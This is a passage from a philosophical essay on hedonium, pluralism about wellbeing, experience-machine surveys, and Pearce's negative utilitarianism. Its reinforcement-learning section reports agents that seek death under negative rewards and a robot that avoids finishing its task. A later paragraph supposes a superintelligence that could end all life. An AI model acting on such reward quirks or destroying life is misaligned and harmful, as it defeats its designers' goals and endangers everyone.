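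Defenders of hedonium explain the appeal of variety more simply, as value conflation. Five seconds on a beach followed by five at a waterfall may seem better than ten seconds on the beach, even if every second of both trips is equally pleasant. They argue that we have counted the pleasure of novelty twice, once in the assumed pleasantness of each second and again when we compare the trips.

Suppose every second of both trips has a valence of 6, so each ten-second trip is worth 60. The waterfall might reach 6 only because the change of scene adds 1 to an experience that would otherwise be worth 5. Someone who adds the thrill of arriving to the 60 then counts it twice. To avoid this, we can imagine that the traveller has amnesia every second, so nothing can feel new. The defender expects the two trips to seem equally good when we picture them this way.

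The case weakens the evidence for Bramble's view without refuting it. People whose pleasures fade with repetition would probably favour variety even if only pleasantness mattered, but Bramble accepts that variety prevents boredom and says that it also matters in another way. The case also raises an awkward question about duration, because on his view, if the tenth second on the beach merely repeats the ninth, it should add nothing, so an hour of unchanging bliss would be worth no more than a moment of it.

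Even if Bramble is right, his rule doesn't necessarily favour rich lives, because it applies only within a single life. An engineer could satisfy it by giving each mind one moment of bliss and then creating another mind, for which the same bliss would be new. The rule would favour variety across the universe only if identical pleasures in different minds also counted as repeats. Even then, the engineer might look for many simple pleasures that each feel different, and ignore friendship and art.

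### Whether complex minds can feel more

Rich lives are more likely to be best on the total view if they are more pleasant. Bramble argues that they are, as another part of his answer to Porky. He distinguishes how noticeable a pleasure is from how pleasant it is. The pleasure of an orgasm is hard to miss, but there may be no more to it than we notice. Love or learning may give us much more pleasure than we notice.

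He gives several reasons for expecting this. Bodily pleasures usually have a location and come on suddenly, and attending to them often enhances them. The pleasures of love, learning and art tend to spread through the whole of experience, build up slowly and require attention to something else. Sidgwick similarly observed that artists get intense pleasure from creating only when they forget about the pleasure. People can certainly be wrong about how they feel. Bramble quotes Daniel Haybron's example of a refrigerator whose owners have stopped hearing its whine and realise how unpleasant it was only when it stops.

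This shows that an experience can be better or worse than we notice, and Bramble's reasons make it plausible that we underrate the pleasures of love and learning. But they don't establish how much we underrate them, or whether the pleasure we fail to notice is large enough to put them above the best bodily pleasures. And if introspection is so unreliable, it is also weak evidence for any ranking of pleasures.

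People's accounts of their best experiences give Bramble some support. Kraut says we judge relationships with our children and absorption in great art to be among the best things in life because we have experienced them. Crisp and Kringelbach describe someone who enjoys *Oberon* more than a glass of lemonade, and the lemonade more than a game of basketball. But the best experiences may not be the most pleasant. Kraut thinks the sound of an orchestra matters more than the pleasure of hearing it, and that we would be disappointed to get the pleasure without the sound.

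Such reports also come only from humans, who get most of their pleasures in the ways evolution provided. The reports can show that people enjoy opera more than lemonade, but not that opera is more pleasant than the strongest pleasure an engineer could produce directly. They don't measure pleasure per joule either.

Crisp and Kringelbach conclude that evidence from neuroscience favours the "bolt-on" view of pleasure, on which the same brain circuits make every enjoyable activity pleasant, from listening to music to drinking lemonade. The rival "dissimilarity" view holds that there is no such common set of circuits. In brain-imaging studies, food, sex, drugs, music, art and loved ones produce very similar patterns of activity in an overlapping network, which includes parts of the prefrontal cortex and deeper structures such as the nucleus accumbens. Researchers had found no separate network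 for intellectual pleasure. Evolution also tends to reuse existing structures, and a common scale would help an animal choose between very different activities.

If the bolt-on view is right, an engineer might be able to activate the circuits without the music. But similar patterns of brain activity don't show that every pursuit can drive the circuits equally hard, or that thought can't raise the limit. Crisp and Kringelbach allow that a dinner party, which combines sensory and social pleasures, might have an effect greater than the sum of its parts. They write that the question remains largely one for introspection and argument until scientists understand such combinations better.

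A complex mind also need not live a rich life. Even if the most intense bliss required a mind larger than a human brain, that mind might use all its extra capacity for bliss and have nothing to talk about. The case for rich lives would be stronger if pleasure required consciousness, and consciousness required memory, plans and beliefs that respond to evidence. The simplest blissful mind would then have to resemble a person in some ways, though it might still be alone with nothing to do.

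### What conversation costs

Giving minds company takes resources, even if it makes them happier. In the online game World of Warcraft, a hundred players scattered across the map need one connection each to the server. If they gather in one place, the server has to send each of them updates on the other ninety-nine, and the game slows down. Simulated people who talk to each other would also have to model each other's thoughts and moods, whereas a simulated Robinson Crusoe would only have to model things like trees and rocks, which is much easier.

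Among n minds, each has n − 1 possible partners. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2. To see what this could mean for pleasure per joule, suppose that each mind uses 1 watt by itself, and that each pair uses another 0.4 watts to keep up its relationship. A mind that knows n − 1 others then uses 1 + 0.2(n − 1) watts, counting half the power of each relationship. If a solitary mind produces 5 units of pleasure per joule, as the pared-down mind did, sociable minds have to be much happier to match it:

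| Minds that all know each other | Pairs | Watts per mind | Pleasure per second each needs to match a solitary mind's yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 units |
| 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 6 units |
| 5 | 10 | 1.8 | 9 units |
| 100 | 4,950 | 20.8 | 104 units |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 200.8 | 1,004 units |

This growth is a smaller problem for friendship than it seems, because people don't need to know everyone. A thousand minds in separate groups of five would form only 2,000 pairs, and each mind would use 1.8 watts however many groups there were. But even two friends paired only with each other would each have to be more than 20% happier than a solitary mind to produce more pleasure per watt. The example also understates the power friends would need, because minds that can hold a conversation would need language and memory, which the pared-down mind lacks.

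An engineer might also reproduce the experience of company without real companions. Bramble doubts that fakes could provide the full pleasures of love, because somebody who doesn't love you will eventually misread your feelings or say slightly the wrong thing, and your experience will suffer even if you never realise why. He concedes that a sufficiently sophisticated machine might work out the right behaviour. It might not need to, since it could copy the experience of someone who really was loved.

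The copy that needs the least computation might be a single moment. For example, a computer might simulate the few seconds in which a man proposes to his girlfriend and hears her say yes, over and over. The simulation would need his memories of the relationship, but would not have to run the years that produced them. Some pleasures may need more time, since Kraut points out that hearing music involves remembering what came before and anticipating what comes next, but a loop of a few minutes could hold a whole song. On Bramble's view, the repeats would add nothing to the man's life, but on the total view every run would count in full.

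It is now possible to say what must be true for conversation to survive. Take a group of g minds, where g is at least 2. Let p be the average pleasure each feels per second, c the power each would use alone with the same abilities, and k the extra power used by each pair. Let r be the highest pleasure per joule that any arrangement without real conversation could achieve, including solitary minds, imitations and loops. Conversation survives optimisation if, for some size of group:

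p / (c + k(g − 1)/2) > r

Even if conversation were the greatest pleasure there is, a universe optimised for pleasure would include it only if talking produced more pleasure per unit of resources than acting directly on whatever circuits produce pleasure. By the same measure, a real partner would have to produce more pleasure than an imitation or a recording, and a conversation that moves on would have to produce more than its best few seconds on repeat. The same test applies to novels, counting the resources needed for reading instead of company.

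If a loop yielded even 1% more pleasure per joule than conversation, and the civilisation could use loops everywhere, it would produce the most pleasure by putting every available joule into loops. Conversation might then remain only among the minds that plan and repair the system, if they needed to talk to do their work.

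## The case that an ideal world needs more than pleasure

Pluralists about wellbeing could accept that arithmetic and still want the conversation to survive, because they value things besides pleasure for their own sake, such as knowledge, friendship, achievement, freedom or contact with reality. In the endlessly repeated marriage proposal, the man feels loved, but nobody loves him and he will never marry anyone. A pluralist would say that the loop leaves out most of what made the moment worth having, and that a universe of such loops, or of hedonium, would lack most of the good it could have contained.

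Valuing other goods besides pleasure isn't enough to guarantee that conclusion. In the earlier invented example, the power that ran one rich mind could have produced an extra 490 units of pleasure per second in pared-down minds. A pluralist who adds the other goods to the total should prefer the rich mind only if its knowledge, friendships and so on are worth more than those 490 units, or 49 times its own pleasure. So pluralists who reject hedonium must believe either that the other goods matter far more than pleasure, or that pleasure is worth much less to a mind that has nothing else.

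### The experience machine

The best-known argument for valuing something besides pleasure comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Users would think they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. He expected most people to refuse to plug in. Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick's Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* quotes his reasons: we want to do things and not just feel as if we were doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with reality.

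Nozick's 1989 version closes some loopholes. People plug in for life and forget that they chose to, so knowing that their pleasures are artificial can't spoil those pleasures. Friendly beings from another galaxy offer the machines to everyone, so nobody has to stay behind to help others. Without that last condition, a hedonistic utilitarian would have a good reason to refuse, because they could produce more happiness by staying outside and persuading two other people to plug in than by plugging in alone.

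Even if nearly everyone refuses the experience machine, that doesn't show that reality is good in itself, any more than the popularity of money shows that money is. Lorenzo Buscicchi's *The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Many people seem to want reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is supposed to be that it is worth wanting. Hedonists can respond by finding a better explanation, and since 2010 philosophers have run experiments to look for one.

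### What people choose, and why

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's original scenario to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 (84%) chose reality. But according to Buscicchi, about a third of the refusers gave reasons that broke the rules of the thought experiment, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction. Philosophers did no better in Guido Löhr's 2018 survey, where 46% of those who chose reality made mistakes of this kind, compared with 39% of the laypeople.

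Felipe De Brigard looked for a different explanation in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). People often prefer what they have simply because they have it, which psychologists call status quo bias. Nozick's readers already live in reality, so De Brigard reversed the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole lives had been simulated and to decide whether to unplug. According to Weijers's *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), each group had about 24 students. Only three of 24 chose real life when it meant a maximum-security prison, compared with half when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. About half also chose real life when De Brigard didn't describe it, but 59% stayed in the machine when he added that life outside was nothing like the one they knew.

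De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they have been living, whether or not it is real. In the chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still attributes the reluctance to plug in partly to status quo bias and risk aversion. But Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that status quo bias favours the machine in the reversed scenario. About half the students still chose a real life they knew nothing about, so something must have outweighed that bias. A wish to live in the real world is the obvious candidate, though curiosity might also explain their choice.

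Weijers tried to take the bias out altogether. He described a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine without noticing the switches, and must now settle permanently in one of them. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Asked what would be best for Boris himself, 54.5% of students favoured the machine. (Rowland gives the sample as 82, but Weijers's notes give 77, which fits the percentage.)

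Weijers also tested intermediate versions to see which changes mattered. In his 2019 talk he put the total shift towards the machine at 40 percentage points. Removing distractions from Nozick's story accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and dividing the stranger's past equally between machine and reality for another 12. Only the last change deals purely with status quo bias. Even if choosing for a stranger also works by weakening that bias, the bias explains at most 24 of the 40 points.

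Someone who picks the machine for Boris doesn't have to be a hedonist either. Rowland notes that they might value reality but value pleasure more, and Boris's machine offers much more pleasure. So Rowland rewrote the story to make the two lives equally happy and put it to 81 people recruited online, 73 of whom said that Boris should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box by accident or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

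Buscicchi says Rowland made a serious mistake by not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. This seems too harsh, because Rowland also asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Buscicchi's stronger objection is that nobody should be completely certain that hedonism is true. If two lives are equally pleasant, even someone who is 99% confident in hedonism should choose the real one, because reality might be worth something and choosing it means giving up no pleasure. Rowland's result is therefore good evidence that most people give reality some value, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it, and anyone who prefers rich lives to hedonium may have to give up a lot.

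Two other studies do ask people to give up pleasure, and they suggest that company and surroundings matter as much as reality in the abstract. In *Nozick's experience machine: An empirical study* (2018), Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven offered people either the machine or an "experience pill" that would make them feel much better while they still perceived the actual world and could see their friends. 29% accepted the machine, and 53% accepted the pill. Many people seem to object more to leaving the world behind than to unearned pleasure.

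The study in Weijers's 2019 talk had a similar result. Of 140 Americans, 42% said the best thing for them would be to accept a permanent place in a machine that offered vastly more enjoyable experiences. Another 101 read the same story but were also told that all their family and friends had already plugged into machines of their own and would have no further contact with them. Of these, 68% said the same. Weijers concludes that people matter to us more than reality does. Pluralists can welcome this, since friendship is on their list of goods. But hedonists can explain it too, because the real world would be much less pleasant without one's friends.

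These machines offer nothing like hedonium, because their users still seem to have adventures, make discoveries and fall in love. Inglis (2021) argues in *The Universal pure pleasure machine* that even a pluralist could therefore choose one. Inglis proposed instead a world in which every being that can feel is plugged into a machine that produces a constant high, like heroin, with no virtual world. Only 5.3% of participants at a Chinese university agreed that this was a good future that we should desire to achieve.

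This is the most relevant of the surveys, because it covers both bare pleasure and a whole world. Buscicchi cautions that people may have imagined the high as boring or disgusting, although by definition it is neither. He also worries that describing a whole world prompts moral judgements, when the question was meant to be about wellbeing. This second worry matters less here, because hedonistic utilitarianism is itself a moral theory about which worlds are best, and nearly everyone surveyed rejected the kind of world that might be best under that theory.

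### Whether pleasure explains the love of reality

Hedonists can accept that these preferences are sincere and still deny that they reveal a second good. Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire for reality. People who keep track of the real world tend to find food, keep their friends and avoid injuries, so they come to want contact with reality for its own sake. They still want it when they consider the machine, where it would no longer bring them more pleasure. Rawlette, then publishing as Sharon Hewitt, argued similarly in 2009 that we can't tell where our unreflective judgements about the machine come from, so we shouldn't treat them as direct evidence of what is good. Both arguments resemble the charge of value conflation, and Silverstein adds an account of how the mistake might arise.

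Buscicchi objects that Silverstein's argument requires psychological hedonism, the claim that people are ultimately motivated only by pleasure. People's refusals to plug in look like counterexamples, and explaining them as an unconscious pursuit of pleasure would make the claim very hard to test. He thinks a weaker claim is plausible, namely that some people refuse partly because the thought of plugging in distresses them.

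Even if Silverstein is right about where the desire comes from, that doesn't show the desire is mistaken. A child might start playing the piano for praise and end up loving music, and we wouldn't conclude that the music is worthless. If a useful origin discredited a value, it would also discredit pleasure, which has a useful origin too. Rawlette could treat pleasure as an exception because we feel its goodness directly, but that again depends on her definition of goodness.

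### Fun, boredom and the one best moment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has defended a view of the far future in which happiness is one of several things that matter. His essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007) begins with a futurist who predicted that pills would one day provide the joy of scientific discovery so well that real science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were possible but said he would make sure never to take them. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if somebody really discovers something and takes joy in it. He would also be disturbed if people fell in love with simulated partners who felt nothing, even if those people never found out.

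In his essays on what he calls Fun Theory, from 2008 and 2009, Yudkowsky asks what people would do in a world without poverty, disease or drudgery. In one, he discusses a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a mind running on a computer that has edited itself to be enthralled by carving table legs and has carved more than 160,000 of them. Yudkowsky doesn't doubt its enjoyment, but he wants people to have challenges that keep teaching them something new, and the character stopped learning from carving long ago. He also wants people to steer their own lives, because if a superintelligence arranged everything for them, they would have comfort without achievement. By "fun" he means something much closer to a good life than to a pleasant feeling, and an engineer could not supply it by increasing valence.

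In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future could lose nearly all its value if just one human value were missing. He imagines a mind that shares almost all our values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time, across all the space it could reach. He also imagines a mind that has our favourite feelings but doesn't care whether they match reality. It would become its own experience machine, feeling that it had helped a friend or made an important discovery without doing either.

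These examples won't convince a hedonist. If the replayed moment is the one with the most pleasure per joule, a mind without boredom has built hedonium, and the hedonist sees nothing wrong with that. But the examples do help to separate two meanings of "boredom". One is an unpleasant feeling, which both sides would be glad to remove. The other is a preference about how one's existence goes, and removing the feeling wouldn't satisfy it. Someone could ask a doctor to cure their boredom at work and still not want to spend a thousand years doing the same job.

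One meditator's report is a little evidence for the second kind. The meditator had learned to enter the jhanas, states of absorption that can involve intense bodily pleasure, and reported that the pleasure became boring after about ten minutes without becoming less intense. The meditator then felt like doing something less pleasant, without expecting any later benefit. If the report is accurate, people don't always want the most pleasant experience available, even when having it requires no sacrifice. A hedonist could answer that boredom is unpleasant, so the state as a whole had become less pleasant even though the bodily pleasure had not.

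### The butterfly and the proxy

If engineers discovered that a butterfly drinking from a marigold produces the most pleasure for the resources used, the total view would imply that we should simulate that moment as many times as possible, forever. Most people who are attracted to hedonistic utilitarianism imagine a future of happy lives, in which people grow up, make plans and remember each other. If they wouldn't swap that future for endless copies of the butterfly's moment, it seems that they cared about happy lives rather than pleasure as such. Pleasure was a good measure of happy lives only because, so far, everything that could feel pleasure has also had a life.

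The same point applies to gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. GDP tends to rise with people's welfare, so promoting it is often sensible. Suppose somebody claims that GDP is what ultimately matters, but agrees that we shouldn't pursue it if it stopped helping people. They have conceded that GDP is a proxy for welfare, and arguing that it will in fact keep helping people doesn't take back the concession. Similarly, arguing that pleasure might require plans and memories, which would make the butterfly universe impossible, doesn't defend hedonism.

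This argument works against anyone who shares the verdict on the butterfly, including the hedonist who says, "That would be terrible, but luckily it can't happen." But the bare possibility that pleasure and happy lives could exist without each other shows only that they are different things, and a hedonist could as easily say that happy lives are a proxy for pleasure. The argument therefore depends on the verdict, and a hedonist who would choose the butterflies hasn't conceded anything.

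A theory of what is good in itself should give the right answer in every possible situation, including those that will never arise, but it is less clear that it must do so in impossible ones. If pleasure by its nature requires a mind with plans and memories, a moment of pleasure without them is as impossible as a square circle, even if we seem able to imagine it. Our reaction to the butterfly would still reveal something about what we care about, but it would be weaker evidence against hedonism because we would be reacting to an incoherent description.

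A utilitarian could avoid the butterfly by counting pleasure only when it belongs to something like a human life. But if pleasure matters only within a life, something else about lives presumably makes them valuable, and the view is no longer hedonism. A strict version of the rule might also exclude the pleasures of some animals. If the rule applied equally to pain, there would be nothing bad about a computer running a single second of agony a trillion times, which is much harder to believe than the claim about bliss.

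### Lives full of everything but pleasure

Pluralists who use strange cases against hedonism also have to answer strange cases against their own view. Pummer (2017), in *Lopsided Lives*, considers lives that contain plenty of knowledge, friendship and other such goods, but no pleasure and a lot of pain. It seems that if a life contains no pleasure and at least some finite amount of pain, its wellbeing can't exceed some finite limit, however much knowledge or friendship we add. Hedonism implies this limit, because on that view knowledge and friendship add nothing in themselves. Pluralists have to add this limit to their theory, and Pummer argues that every way of doing so has an implausible consequence.

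They might set a threshold, say 1,000 units of pain. Lives at or above the threshold have limited wellbeing, while lives below it can be as good as you like if they contain enough knowledge and friendship. Suppose two people are alike except that one suffers 1,000 units of pain and the other 999.99. If both keep gaining the same additional knowledge and friendship, the second life can eventually be worth a billion units, while the first never exceeds its limit, say 50. An extra 0.01 units of pain has then made a difference of nearly a billion units of wellbeing. Pummer calls this hypersensitivity. Making the threshold vague may not help, because on a leading theory of vagueness the jump still occurs at some point, even though it is indeterminate where.

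Alternatively, they might limit how much the other goods can contribute to any life. Pummer gives an example in which the contribution gets closer and closer to 1,000 units without reaching it. The four lives here contain no pain and equal pleasure:

| Units of pleasure | Units of other goods | What the other goods add to wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 300 |
| 100 | 200 | 999 |
| 100 | 500 | 999.99 |
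| 100 | 20,000,000 | 999.999 |

Going from 5 units of other goods to 200 adds 699 units to a person's wellbeing, but going from 500 to 20 million adds less than a hundredth of a unit. Pummer finds it implausible that a small difference should matter so much and a gigantic one hardly at all. Diminishing returns don't seem absurd in themselves, since a person's tenth close friend may well add less than the first. They are harder to accept for very long lives, because someone who kept making friends and learning things at an ordinary human rate for a million years would gain almost nothing from it after the early part.

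A third option is to deny that such lives are possible, because nobody in constant agony could pay enough attention to learn much or be a good friend. Pummer accepts this for humans, but asks us to imagine swapping a blissful and knowledgeable being's pleasures for pains, with nothing else changed. Whether that is possible depends on what pleasure is. Pummer assumes it is a felt quality, which might be swapped for another, much as red might look to one person the way green looks to the rest of us. If Heathwood is right that pleasure depends on desire, the swap would also change what the being wants, and probably what it does.

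Pummer suggests that these difficulties may push theories of wellbeing into a "big crunch", from long lists of goods back to something as simple as hedonism. But hedonists have a similar problem with Haydn and the oyster. Those who think no length of faint pleasure could be worth more than a thousand years of ecstasy also need either a threshold or a limit, with the same results. Pummer answers that they should give up this judgement, because it is weaker than our conviction that it matters how long a pleasure lasts. Pluralists will say that their conviction about knowledge and friendship is just as strong.

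They could also avoid the problem by saying that knowledge and friendship add to a life only when somebody enjoys them, much as Yudkowsky says that a discovery needs joy to have its full value. This gives up less than it seems to. Suppose a unit of pleasure is worth 1 by itself and 5 when a person takes it in a real friendship. A life without pleasure then gets nothing from friendship, so the limit holds. An extra unit of pleasure adds at most 5 units of wellbeing, so there is no sudden jump. Pummer objects that we can imagine the enjoyment gradually fading until only the friendship is left, and ask whether that is worth anything. On this view, it isn't. That will disappoint people who think discoveries improve even a miserable scientist's own life, but it is easier to accept than hypersensitivity.

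This version of pluralism still leaves much of the case for hedonium intact, though. If the other goods only multiply the value of pleasure, they can make up for only a limited shortage of it. With a multiplier of 5, the hundred pared-down minds in the earlier example would still be worth ten times as much as the rich mind that uses the same power.

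## Ideal worlds in which ending suffering comes first

Pearce also denies that anyone has a duty to fill the universe with hedonium. As a negative utilitarian, he puts ending suffering first, and thinks a civilisation that has ended it has no further duty to produce more pleasure from its matter and energy. In his view, it can keep its science and its love affairs even if hedonium would produce pleasure more efficiently. His reason doesn't depend on friendship or knowledge being good in themselves.

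### Life between +70 and +100

In the interview *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (Pearce and Raal, 2025), Pearce describes human experience as running from −10 to +10, and imagines redesigned beings whose experience runs from +70 to +100. The numbers are only schematic, but constant happiness needn't be monotonous, because these beings' worst and best moments are 30 points apart, compared with 20 for humans.

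A being that burned its hand might drop from +95 to +75, and would look after the hand to return to +95. An argument with a friend might cause a smaller dip. In *The Pinprick Argument* (BLTC Research, 2005), Pearce calls such dips functional analogues of pain and anxiety. He expects them to preserve people's sensitivity to harm and their critical judgement, which uniform bliss could not.

Pearce sees three ways to end suffering: electrodes, drugs and genes. He prefers genes, because children could be born with a higher default level of wellbeing, without needing lifelong medication. For wild animals he proposes gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a population even when it lowers the animals' chances of survival. He thinks they could limit fertility and turn predators into herbivores. The whole plan is biological, partly because he doubts that digital computers can have unified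 minds.

Pearce's evidence that people can function like this comes from exceptionally cheerful people. In Pearce and Joy's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2025), another interview, he mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels hardly any pain, and suggests studying such people for the hidden drawbacks of innate happiness. They show that a high default mood is compatible with an ordinary life, but not that anyone could always feel better than neutral, since even very cheerful people have bad days.

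It is also unclear how much of us would survive the change. Pearce tells cautious audiences that a higher default mood would leave their values and relationships intact. But in *Superintelligence, Superlongevity, and Superhappiness*, a manifesto from July 2026, he dismisses this reassurance as "just verbiage" and says people would become different creatures. He predicts that these creatures will choose not to understand suffering, because understanding it deeply would drive anyone insane. That seems risky for a civilisation whose first priority is to prevent suffering, since it might fail to recognise suffering in an unfamiliar animal or machine.

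### How differences alone can guide a mind

Reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems, gives a simple model of how a mind could be guided without ever feeling worse than neutral. At each step, the system receives a number called a reward, and it learns to act in ways that maximise the total. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) considers a system with a fixed lifespan and adds the same large constant to every reward, which makes all the rewards positive without changing the system's best course of action.

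Suppose a creature with three hours to live has a thorn in its foot. Pulling the thorn out hurts, but leaving it in causes a duller pain that lasts.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the thorn out | −4 | +3 | +3 | +2 |
| Leave it in | −2 | −2 | −2 | −6 |
| Pull it out, with 80 added to each hour | +76 | +83 | +83 | +242 |
| Leave it in, with 80 added to each hour | +78 | +78 | +78 | +234 |

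Pulling the thorn out is better by 8 points both times. If rₜ is the reward at step t, c is the constant and T is the number of steps, then:

Σ(rₜ + c) = Σrₜ + cT

Every plan gains the same amount, cT, which is 240 points here, so their order can't change. The order also can't change in an endless life where each step's reward counts for a fraction γ of what it would have counted for one step earlier, because every plan then gains c/(1 − γ).

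Shifted rewards may still be harder to learn from. With γ at 0.99, adding 80 to each reward adds 8,000 to the estimated value of every plan, and a small error in estimating that 8,000 could hide a difference of 8 between plans. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) found in *Reward Centering* that shifting all the rewards by a constant made standard learning methods perform much worse. The problem went away when the system subtracted the average of its past rewards from each new one. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that a version of this correction improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm tested. A blissful mind might similarly have to track how far each moment's pleasure is from its usual level.

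The constant does matter if the creature can end its own life. Suppose the thorn won't come out and being dead counts as 0. Three more hours of life are worth −6, so the creature does better by dying at once. Adding 80 to each hour makes those three hours worth 234, while death is still worth 0, so the creature does better by living. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version of this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* for an idealised agent that knows how its environment works. The agent avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are always negative.

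Tasks that end can cause a similar problem. A robot that gets a reward of −1 for each hour of washing-up and 0 for each hour afterwards will hurry to finish. If an engineer adds 80 only to the working hours, the robot gets 79 an hour until it finishes, so it will try never to finish. The engineer can fix this by adding 80 to the hours afterwards too.

The same reasoning applies to the hedonistic utilitarian's total. Adding a constant c to the value of every moment of experience raises the value of a future by c multiplied by its total conscious time. This can't change the ranking of two futures with equal conscious time, but it can change whether creating more minds is good or bad. A utilitarian therefore has to know where zero is, and can't learn this from a creature's choices between lives of the same length.

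### Whether the pain would really be gone

If adding 80 to every reward doesn't change how a creature behaves, perhaps it doesn't change how the creature feels either, which is a difficulty for Pearce. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* quotes the AI researcher Len Schubert on a robot with an injured leg. If the robot gets pleasure from nursing the injury, it will try to get injured, and if it gets pleasure from narrowly avoiding injury, it will seek out danger. Raising all its feelings by the same amount avoids both problems, but an injured robot would still yell for help exactly as if it were suffering, and Schubert doubts that its pain would be gone.

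This is a serious problem for functionalists, who hold that what a mental state is depends on what it does. For them, a uniform shift that leaves all the processing as it was only relabels the pain. Pearce, however, wants to change how minds work, and the Reducing Suffering essay itself suggests one way this might be possible. Brain cells can't fire at a negative rate, and animals seem to have evolved partly separate systems for reward and punishment. An engineer might leave out the punishment system and use dips in the reward system as warnings. The reward system would then have to be active nearly all the time to have room to drop, and this would use more energy.

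The essay concludes that a working civilisation probably can't eliminate pain completely, because some systems would always have to respond to bad news much as animals in pain do. That seems too pessimistic if a mind can want something better without wanting its present experience to stop. Someone enjoying a good film may leave at once to meet a friend, even though the film isn't painful. Similarly, a being that dropped from +95 to +75 could be just as quick to return to +95. One test is whether it would prefer the experience at +75 to no experience at all, but Tomasik points out that simple learning systems have no concept of death and can't make that comparison.

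### Why a negative utilitarian wants paradise

Pearce and Joy discuss why Pearce, as a negative utilitarian, wants much more than painless contentment. He counts boredom, disappointment and even the faintest regret that life isn't better as suffering, so for him abolishing all suffering means making life too wonderful for anyone to feel them. This doesn't quite establish the need for superhuman bliss, because an engineer who could remove the capacity for regret could do so at a hedonic level of +1 as easily as at +70.

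Pearce's second reason is that he accepts the label "lexical" negative utilitarian, meaning that he thinks less suffering is always better and that happiness matters only in choosing between outcomes with equal suffering. He would therefore refuse to live in Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose delights depend on the torment of one child. He tells Raal that he would also refuse a genie's offer to increase both his own pleasure and someone else's suffering, even if his pleasure grew faster. Classical utilitarians would have to accept that offer.

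But the tie-breaker undermines Pearce's claim that his view wouldn't require replacing a blissful civilisation with utilitronium. Neither contains any suffering, so the tie-breaker favours utilitronium, which contains more happiness. To avoid this, he has to say that happiness creates no duties, and he does say elsewhere that all our duties end once suffering is gone. His view then wouldn't require the replacement, but it wouldn't forbid it either if nobody suffered in the process.

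### The empty universe

If only suffering matters, a universe with nobody in it is as good as any universe could be. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) traces this objection to negative utilitarianism back to Ingemar Hedenius, a Swedish philosopher who raised it against his own view in 1955. R. N. Smart published the best-known version in 1958, arguing that negative utilitarianism would require anyone who could painlessly kill everyone to do so.

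Pearce's answer is mostly practical. He argues that a negative utilitarian should oppose any plan to end all life, because the planning would cause distress and the attempt would almost certainly fail. He adds that humans or their descendants are the only creatures on Earth that could ever rescue wild animals from suffering. He also wants the law to treat life as sacred. But he admits to Raal that he would press a switch that ended all suffering by ending all life, if one existed. A superintelligence that could kill everyone instantly and without warning might have that option.

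The objection is harder to accept when there is hardly any suffering left. One example is a blissful civilisation in which one person will one day feel a pinprick. Pearce replies that people would be terrified to learn that someone might destroy them to prevent it, and that this fear would be far worse than the pinprick. He concedes that the reply needs more work, and it fails if nobody finds out in advance.

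A negative utilitarian could instead give absolute priority only to extreme suffering. Many people would refuse 70 years of the worst possible torture, whatever bliss came afterwards, but would accept a pinprick for a good holiday. On this view, though, happiness could outweigh a pain just below the threshold but not a very slightly worse one. Haydn's admirers face the same problem with superior pleasures. The rule also has odd consequences for everyday choices. If chocolate ice cream carried a slightly higher risk of leading to extreme suffering than vanilla, you would have to order vanilla, however much you preferred chocolate.

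Knutsson argues that classical utilitarians cannot fairly raise the objection about killing. Their own theory implies that it would be right to painlessly kill everyone in a paradise free of suffering and replace them with beings whose total wellbeing was slightly higher. Pearce adds that if all the pleasures and pains in the world exactly balanced, one more pinprick would give a classical utilitarian a reason to end the world.

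These parallels show that both theories can require killing everyone, but they don't remove the more basic worry that negative utilitarianism gives happiness too little weight. Knutsson deliberately leaves that worry aside. A strict negative utilitarian would destroy a paradise to prevent a pinprick, while a classical utilitarian would destroy it only to get more happiness or to avoid a future in which pain outweighed pleasure.

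### Whether the worst pain outweighs the best pleasure

Most people who put suffering first think that pain can be worse than pleasure can be good. Shulman suspects that this reflects our evolutionary history, which wouldn't constrain the design of hedonium or dolorium. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, he argues that we should expect hedonium to produce as much pleasure per joule as dolorium produces pain. If intense feeling requires memory, reflection or links to decision-making, pleasure and pain should require them equally.

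In the comments on Shulman's post, the writer Gwern objected that far more arrangements of matter are deadly than healthy, and that anyone can cause horrific pain by stimulating a nerve, whereas pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman replied that these are facts about animals. Evolution attached pain to injury, and injuries are easy to detect at a particular spot in the body, but an artificial mind need not work that way. This answers Gwern's examples, but it gives little positive reason to think that H and D are equal, beyond our not knowing of a relevant difference.

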